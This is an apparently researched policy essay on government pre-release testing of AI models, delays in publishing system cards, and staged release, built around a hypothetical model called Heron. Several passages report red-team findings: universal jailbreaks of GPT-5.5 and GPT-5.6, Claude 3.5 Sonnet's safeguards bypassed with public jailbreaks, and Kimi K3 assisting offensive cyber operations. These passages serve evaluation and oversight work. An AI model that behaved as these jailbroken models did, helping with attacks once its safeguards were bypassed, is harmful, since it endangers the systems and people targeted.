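Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions that an earlier draft of the order, from May, reportedly gave the government 90 days. Some companies wanted 14 days. For Heron, which goes to forty security firms on 27 April, the three options would have worked out as follows.

| Government access | Starts on | Days before the company's decision | State of the model |
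|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 27 January | 83 | Unfinished; staff start using it five weeks later |
| 30 days (final order) | 28 March | 23 | In the middle of the company's own main tests |
| 14 days (some companies' preference) | 13 April | 7 | Close to the version customers will get |

An eight-week hacking exercise would fit only into the 90-day window. But the government would spend much of that time testing an unfinished version of the model, and would have to repeat the important tests near the end because the results might not hold for the finished one. With 14 days, testers get a nearly finished model and have a week to report useful findings before the company decides. Thirty days is a reasonable compromise if the government uses all of them and the company is willing to move its launch date. If the date is fixed, a serious finding on day 25 would come after the company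 has decided.

The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that gave the NSA five days would still comply with the order. The 30 days are counted back from release to trusted partners, although Gizmodo describes them as coming before "wider release". Heron reaches everyone on 11 May, 44 days after 28 March. The government could use the extra two weeks to influence general release, but the forty firms would already have the model.

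### The framework is finished but unpublished

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework and would meet companies the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but still not public (*The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

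Pressure to publish came quickly. In August, U.S. senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to ask the administration to set out the public process and standards it uses to limit access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. By 9 September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework's release, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. Companies that take part do not have to release their results or say that they took part.

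The administration had apparently still not published the framework by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it has reorganized the staff who would run it. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and has had no permanent director since July. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that critics feared political staff might soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

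In the latest federal step, officials met on 3 December with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the listed commitments involves publishing the results of government tests.

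### What outsiders cannot check

Suppose the NSA tests Heron in April and says nothing. A hospital considering the model cannot tell whether Heron fell below the threshold, crossed it and went through a month of testing, or whether the company never submitted it to the government. If the company announces that the government reviewed Heron, the hospital still does not know which version officials tested, for how long, or whether they objected, and it could easily take the announcement to mean that Heron passed.

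Rival developers cannot know whether the NSA applies the same threshold to everyone or changes it for a company the White House favours. Stan noted that the administration largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, so the large firms that had already seen the document were best placed to prepare for a review. A start-up with a strong coding model would have to approach the NSA without knowing what the agency was looking for.

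Errors are also harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert checks either decision. A badly designed test could give a dangerous model a low score, and outside researchers would be unable to notice.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If developers knew the benchmark questions, they could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, making the scores unreliable. Publishing a threshold would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. Reporting that Heron is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks would show criminals which model to use and spies which one to steal. And if the test tasks rely on the NSA's own hacking methods, the agency cannot explain its results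 without revealing those methods.

In June, according to Gizmodo, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, because they worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over who should do that work may have contributed to the pause.

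Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to have CAISI resume publishing its research on frontier AI models "to the extent possible". In his letter, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models, and he supported the NSA's role. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe products, as CAISI had done when it published security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

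That seems the right test, and the present arrangement fails it. There are strong security reasons to withhold the questions, the successful attacks and probably the threshold, but only weak ones to withhold the framework, which is not classified. An attacker would also seem to gain little from a short notice that the government had tested a given version of Heron between two dates and told the company about its concerns.

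The Federation of American Scientists suggests a way to check the secret part without publishing it. Government-contracted research centres that take no money from AI developers could examine the NSA's benchmarks and test results inside secure facilities, while the agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time and cost to a review that has only 30 days, but a second set of experts could then spot a bad test. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which should be easier because they describe organisations and reveal nothing about a model.

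### Who tests first

Until September 2026, UK AISI's role in testing before release depended mainly on its relationships with the companies. Then Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relayed the report on 24 September, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before American partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

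Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described this as a first for the company. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested beforehand. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee about both cases. It is unclear whether the White House request explains the difference. American officials may have finished with Astra early enough to let UK AISI test it, or OpenAI may have shared it before the request arrived.

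The order of testing matters because the time before a launch is short. If both governments got Heron on 6 April, each would have 21 days to test it before the forty firms got it. If UK AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish and they took two weeks, it would get the model on 20 April, the day the company makes its decision, and have seven days to test it before release. If the Americans took three weeks, it would have no time before release. The company could avoid this by starting the American review earlier or postponing the launch, but skipping the British test would be easier than either.

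The American argument for testing first is that a model good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it, and each additional holder is someone else it could be stolen from. The argument for testing in parallel is that the two teams can catch each other's mistakes, and that British hospitals and banks will face the same attacks as American ones. Testing one after the other could also have an advantage if the second team built on the first team's results. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, but the British would need those results quickly for them to be of much use.

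The policy ended less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the news the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would have access to the most powerful models before release. UK AISI's early test of Claude Mythos 5.2, released the next month, suggests the change took effect.

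Neither government has published the terms, so outsiders don't know how many days UK AISI now gets or whether the Americans still go first. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (carried by NDTV Profit in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

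### Early access is not early disclosure

Early access to a model lets a tester learn about it sooner, but does not determine when anyone else will see the results. If CAISI finished its work on Heron on 17 April, the government's disclosure lag would be −10 days. If CAISI then published nothing, there would be no public disclosure lag to measure. A company could truthfully say that the government had tested its model in advance, even though its customers knew no more about the risks.

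The Congressional Research Service observed that CAISI's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Publication was therefore optional, though for a while the two governments did publish. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on two American models they had tested before release, but both reports came out after customers had the models.

| Model | Release | Government findings published | Disclosure lag |
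|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

According to the Claude report, American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using jailbreaks that were already public. The developer had the findings before release. Customers could have used this result on the first day, but the public did not see it until four weeks after release.

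Kimi K3 is the most interesting of the three because it had two release dates. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to let people download its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, according to Callahan (2026) in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*. The testers found that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. This warning came a week after people could start using Moonshot's own service, but companies planning to run the model on their own computers had it four days before the weights were due.

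The assessment also came out during the pause on CAISI's public reports, so the pause had at least one exception. An exception was probably easier to make for a Chinese model than for an American one, since the US government had no agreement with Moonshot to honour and had a strong reason to publicise the model's faults. But the assessment covered less than it might have. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI had published more freely earlier in the year. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May.

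The public now learns the results of government tests on American models mostly from the companies' system cards. When OpenAI or Anthropic includes UK AISI's findings in a card published on launch day, the public sees them sooner after release than it saw the two governments' findings in 2024. But readers usually cannot check the company's summary against the testers' own report, because the testers have not published one.

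## How late public safety reports have come

Anthropic and OpenAI have usually published their system cards on the day of release. Google and xAI have sometimes published theirs weeks later, and OpenAI has released some models without a separate card. In each case below, the company itself decided to release the model.

### What the companies promised

At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other developers pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google agreed to include its safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and effects on fairness and bias, and the results of testers' attacks on the model. Google could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible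 to publish.

In Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies that included xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to disclose what their models could do and which uses were inappropriate, to be open about how they assessed risk, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but were supposed to share those details with their home governments.

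Neither pledge set a deadline or defined the day of release, so a company that published a month after release could say it had kept its pledge. The White House pledge also covered only models beyond the current frontier, and each company decided for itself whether a new model qualified.

### Sixteen releases

The table counts from the first day that members of the public could use a model, even if the company called it a preview, an experiment or a beta. The last column instead counts from the wider release that followed.

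| Model | First public access | System card | Disclosure lag | Lag without early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | 0 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks | About −2 months |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 days | 0 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | – |
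| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days | 0 days |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 days | Up to 42 days |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 1 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 16 days | 0 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 days | 0 days |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | Mid-February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 7 weeks | −7 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 days | 0 days |
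| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 0 days | 0 days |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 days | 0 days |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 days | 0 days |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | 0 days |

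Six of the cards came late, but four of those look on time or early if early access doesn't count as release. OpenAI first sold Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to its highest-paying subscribers. It published the card 23 days later, when it opened the tool to cheaper plans.

xAI began using early builds of Grok 4.1 to answer some of its ordinary users on 1 November 2025, without announcing the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day of the official launch. Grok 4.20 was in public beta from February 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, acknowledges that people could already use the model in xAI's web and mobile apps. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April as the date of general availability on that platform. Someone counting from then could call the card a week early.

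A company can publish a model card on the day it releases a preview, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. One argument for leaving previews out is that they often have fewer users and tighter limits. Another is that the company may change the model before the final release, so the preview's card could soon be out of date. But people can still misuse a preview, and the company can always update the card.

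Even the first column leaves out some early users. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In the table, these partners count as testers rather than customers.

A card can also come out well before most people can use a model. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview while giving the model only to cybersecurity firms. That was in April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of that class, so other software companies had two months' notice of what such a model could do.

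The table includes the best-known failures to publish on time and only a selection of the reports that were on time, so its average lag would be a poor estimate of the industry's.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: late, then thin

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card.

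Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long when it arrived in mid-April. By then Google was also making the model widely available to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and noted that it left out important results, such as whether testers had managed to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

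Bankston thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and withheld the results until the model left preview. Google's statement of 2 April supports the second explanation, at least for the tests it had planned. If so, Google could have published those results on the first day.

Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It promised a longer technical report with the final version and said it would publish a more complete safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that this would leave out versions Google later trained for special purposes, such as coding, even though the extra training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Google published the longer technical report in June.

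In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, to publish reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the exact dates of their work. The first two demands would have closed the gaps in the Seoul pledge.

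Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. It had not answered when *Fortune* asked in April whether the institute had tested the model. Google confirmed this 157 days after the model's release but did not make clear whether the institute had tested it before or after the release.

### Grok 4: a card after six weeks

xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) recounted. The company published no card and did not tell *Fortune* whether it would. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, also quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher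 at the rival developer Anthropic, who called the lack of reporting "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" 20 August, so an earlier version may have existed. *Fortune* reported on 17 July that there was still no model card. The card was therefore first published between 8 and 42 days after the model's release.

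Customers had been using Grok 4 for weeks before they could read its safety results and xAI's description of its safeguards. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the model scored 60% through xAI's programming interface and 71% on the web, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI described biology as the area of highest concern and said it had added filters to block help with biological weapons.

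The card also gives little information about the safeguards in place at launch. xAI reported results for the versions available in August, and many of those results depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. xAI had changed that prompt after the July launch, when users noticed Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Refusal rates measured with the August prompt may therefore not apply to the model as it was launched.

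xAI had shortened its lag by the summer of 2026, after it began trading as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on the 14th. But California's SB 53 was in force by then, so even six days may have been too long unless the company had published the required findings elsewhere.

### GPT-4.1: no card planned

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, and o3, released two days later, did have one.

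This argument fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covered only models beyond the state of the art, but it is weaker as an argument about safety. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points on a test of software engineering. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's risks to be below its danger thresholds, but Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether the same was true of GPT-4.1. Tests of o3 give a rough upper limit on what a weaker model can do, but a customer cannot learn from them how easily someone can get past GPT-4.1's own safeguards.

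OpenAI posted GPT-4.1's scores on standard safety tests in a new online hub on 14 May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. This was 30 days after the model's release. OpenAI never wrote a system card for it.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and its sibling's card

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The launch-day document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), covers only the first. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky tasks, including biological research. ("SOTA" means state of the art.)

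Mahajan and the co-author had discovered the problem when they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, an error that cost them $6,000. Pro scored much higher, but when they looked for official safety results to compare, they found none. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2 but gives no separate name for Pro. The two estimated that Pro had led on such tasks for at least two months without any published safety tests of its own.

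Readers then pointed out that a Pro version is probably the same model using more computing power to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The two authors accepted this and corrected their post. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for o3-pro in 2025, when it referred readers to o3's card.

The argument for a shared system card is that anyone can run the ordinary version many times and choose the best answer, so if that version is safe to release, Pro should be too. This holds only if testers give the ordinary version as much computing as Pro uses. OpenAI has not always relied on this argument, and it tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology because extra computing can raise scores and the ordinary version was already close to a risk threshold.

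For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it generally treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately when the extra computing could change the risk or the safeguards needed. The GPT-5.4 card gave no such explanation. Still, the gap in coverage for GPT-5.4 Pro was less serious than the missing card for GPT-4.1, because Pro's underlying model had been through a full set of published tests. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

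### Late, thin or never written

Customers eventually learn what they needed to know from a late card, but they may never learn it from a card with little detail, even if it comes out on time. When a company writes no card, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any tests.

Meta published Llama 4's model card when it released the model, but the card gave little detail about safety testing. In a late 2025 comparison of developers' published evaluations, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had mentioned testing whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but had not described its methods. Meta reported nothing on whether the model could do AI research by itself or might deceive its operators. The institute found no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

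Disclosure lag does not measure how much a company tested or reported. A company that published one page on launch day would have a lag of zero, even if it had stopped testing for a risk altogether. In the week it released o3, OpenAI removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people, from the list of risks it would assess before release. The o3 card was on time, and would have been even without a persuasion test.

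Corrections also come late, as they did for Astra's health scores. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August 2026 and corrected it five days later. The change log lists new results for tests of hacking, self-harm and honesty. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added a warning that seeing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic changed one description of Fable 5's alignment risk from "low" to "very low" 16 days after release, to match the rest of the card. Correcting errors is much better than leaving them in place, but people who read the cards on launch day relied on the earlier versions.

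Companies have kept their promises to publish safety reports on time better than some promises that are much harder to keep, such as pledges to pause if a model comes close to a danger line. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to do so unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

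### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, describes the change as a drop from months to days for some models. The newspaper compared this with GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for about six months before releasing it in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities surfaced only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster.

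That is plausible for benchmarks, because a computer can ask thousands of questions overnight. It is less plausible for work in which people learn as they go, such as looking for new jailbreaks or following up strange behaviour. Suppose testers need 40 hours on average to find a serious jailbreak, and are equally likely to find one in any hour. A ten-hour search will find one about 22% of the time, and an 80-hour search about 86% of the time. If both searches fail, the company can truthfully write in its card after either one that testers found no serious jailbreak, but the 80-hour search is far stronger evidence.

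It is hard to know how widespread the change was, because the *Financial Times* relied mostly on unnamed sources and developers do not routinely publish the hours spent on each test. Testing time also depends on what one counts, since a company may spend months testing early snapshots and only a few days on the final version. A zero in the table does not guarantee that testers had much time. OpenAI published the o3 card on the day of release, less than a week after the newspaper's report, but METR said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

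GPT-5.5's card also came out on time. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified serious attacks. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so readers of the card had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the changes worked.

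Testing time does not always shrink. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks for safety work. Astra still has a lag of zero in the table, the same as o3, which OpenAI reportedly hurried.

### What governments may already have known

The table covers only what the public could read. Regulators and government testers may have seen the same results earlier, or seen results that no company ever published. The table omits the details that companies share with governments under the Seoul pledge and the Model Reports they give the AI Office, because these disclosures have no public date.

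A long public lag therefore does not prove that officials were uninformed, and a punctual card does not prove that they had any warning.

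## Staged release and what each stage can show

A company that releases a model in stages can learn from real use while few people have the model, and it can still call off the wider launch.

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the weights of each released version, so OpenAI could not have taken them back. Companies now more often run one model on their own servers and gradually give more people access, which they can later revoke.

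### Setting the rules before anyone gets access

Before the forty security firms get access on 27 April, Heron's maker should write down what it will record, what result would stop the next stage, and who decides. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets access | What the company records | What stops the next stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, from 2 March | The company's engineers | Every action the model takes on company systems | Any unexplained attempt to get around a security control | Head of safety |
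| Release, 27 April | Forty security firms | Requests that the monitors flag, and a random sample of the rest | A jailbreak that works on many kinds of dangerous request | A leadership committee, on 8 May |
| General release, 11 May | Anyone | The same, plus reports from users and researchers | There is no next stage, but a serious failure leads to restricted access | The same committee |

The monitors will miss some failures, so staff read a random sample of the unflagged requests to estimate how many.

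The stopping rule needs the most care. By 8 May the company has announced a launch date and promised the model to customers. If a jailbreak turns up that week, someone will argue that it is too obscure to matter, and that argument is harder to win if the company wrote the rule in April.

OpenAI had a rule of this kind for Astra. In August 2026, after testing the model, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework then required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote the rule and judged its own compliance, but it had at least committed to the rule before it knew the result. If a company will move to the next stage whatever it finds, staging only divides the launch into steps.

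### Claude Mythos Preview: a model for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and voluntarily limited it to organisations that look after important software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders who had the model first could repair their systems before attackers got anything similar.

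Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more, which would bring the total to roughly 200.

Anthropic's monitors watched for misuse but did not block the partners' requests, according to a set of notes on the system card that is also called *Project Glasswing*. This suited the partners, whose work includes writing attacks to test their own defences. It could also have shown Anthropic where a blocking filter would have interfered with legitimate work, because the monitors would have flagged those requests. But it could not show how well such a filter would withstand a determined attacker, since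 the partners had no filter to get past.

The partners' experience could only inform decisions about later models, beginning with Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said that it did not plan a general release of the model they used, and that its eventual goal was for customers to use models of this class safely.

By September Anthropic was releasing one model with two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public version declines high-risk questions about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model, while vetted organisations get looser limits. Some users may therefore stay at the restricted stage permanently.

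*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with GPT-2's and suggests that a company can promote a model by calling it too dangerous to release, but accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. Outsiders could not check whether it was by trying the model, but they could examine the company's evidence in the 244-page system card noted in Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

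### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with chosen partners

The government had much more say over GPT-5.6. OpenAI spent about a month briefing officials on the model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model's three versions (Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna) to about 20 companies.

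This clearance was informal, since no law made OpenAI wait. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government who was taking part, while reporters described the customers as pre-approved. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent officials a list of names and got feedback, but its executives could not say how the White House made its choices.

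Officials supported a wider launch as long as further testing raised no concerns, but neither they nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly what would count as a concern. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards would stop misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. During those two weeks, it also kept having people attack the safeguards, in addition to automated attacks that had used about 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

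The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of misuse testing before the general release, some within hours, according to Penligent's summary of the final system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI could not have launched on 9 July if it had required a round with no universal jailbreaks. It evidently settled for fixing the known attacks and relying on other protections, such as monitoring and account bans. There is a case for that, because a company that waits for a model nobody can jailbreak may never release one. But outsiders can assess the choice only if the company states its rule for deciding when to release.

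In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its announcement of the general release, OpenAI said that Sol's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company chose caution while admitting that the safeguards may obstruct legitimate work, so it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI credited its partners with helping to strengthen the defences but did not separate their findings from those of its hired testers, so it is hard to tell how much the preview itself added.

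OpenAI objected to making the process a "long-term default", arguing that limiting access kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while the administration worked out the testing process under Executive Order 14409.

The objection is stronger against government selection of customers than against staging. OpenAI's own reason for a phased release, given in the same announcement, was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also focused on the government's role. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described a "backdoor licensing regime",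 and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or an appeal, a company left off the list cannot find out whether officials had a security reason.

### How much a trial without failures proves

Suppose that each use of Heron has the same small probability, p, of causing a serious failure, and that one use does not affect another. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

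chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has a 63% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 uses.

The company has the opposite problem. It has seen no failures and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual method is to find the value of p that would give a clean trial only 5% of the time:

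(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a trial with no failures would be less than about 5%.

| Trial uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million later uses |
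|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |

If each of the forty firms uses Heron about 180 times a day, they will reach 100,000 uses in the two weeks before general release. Even if none of those uses fails, the company cannot rule out about 3,000 failures in the next 100 million. The true number may be far lower, or zero. Whether the company can accept that uncertainty depends on the kind of failure, since 3,000 rude answers would matter much less than 3,000 working attacks on hospital networks.

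A longer trial lowers the figure only slowly. To bring it down from 3,000 to 30, the firms would need ten million uses without a failure, which would take almost four years at the same pace. No company will wait that long, so a small first stage can find common faults but cannot rule out rare ones.

### Why the true risk may be higher than the bound

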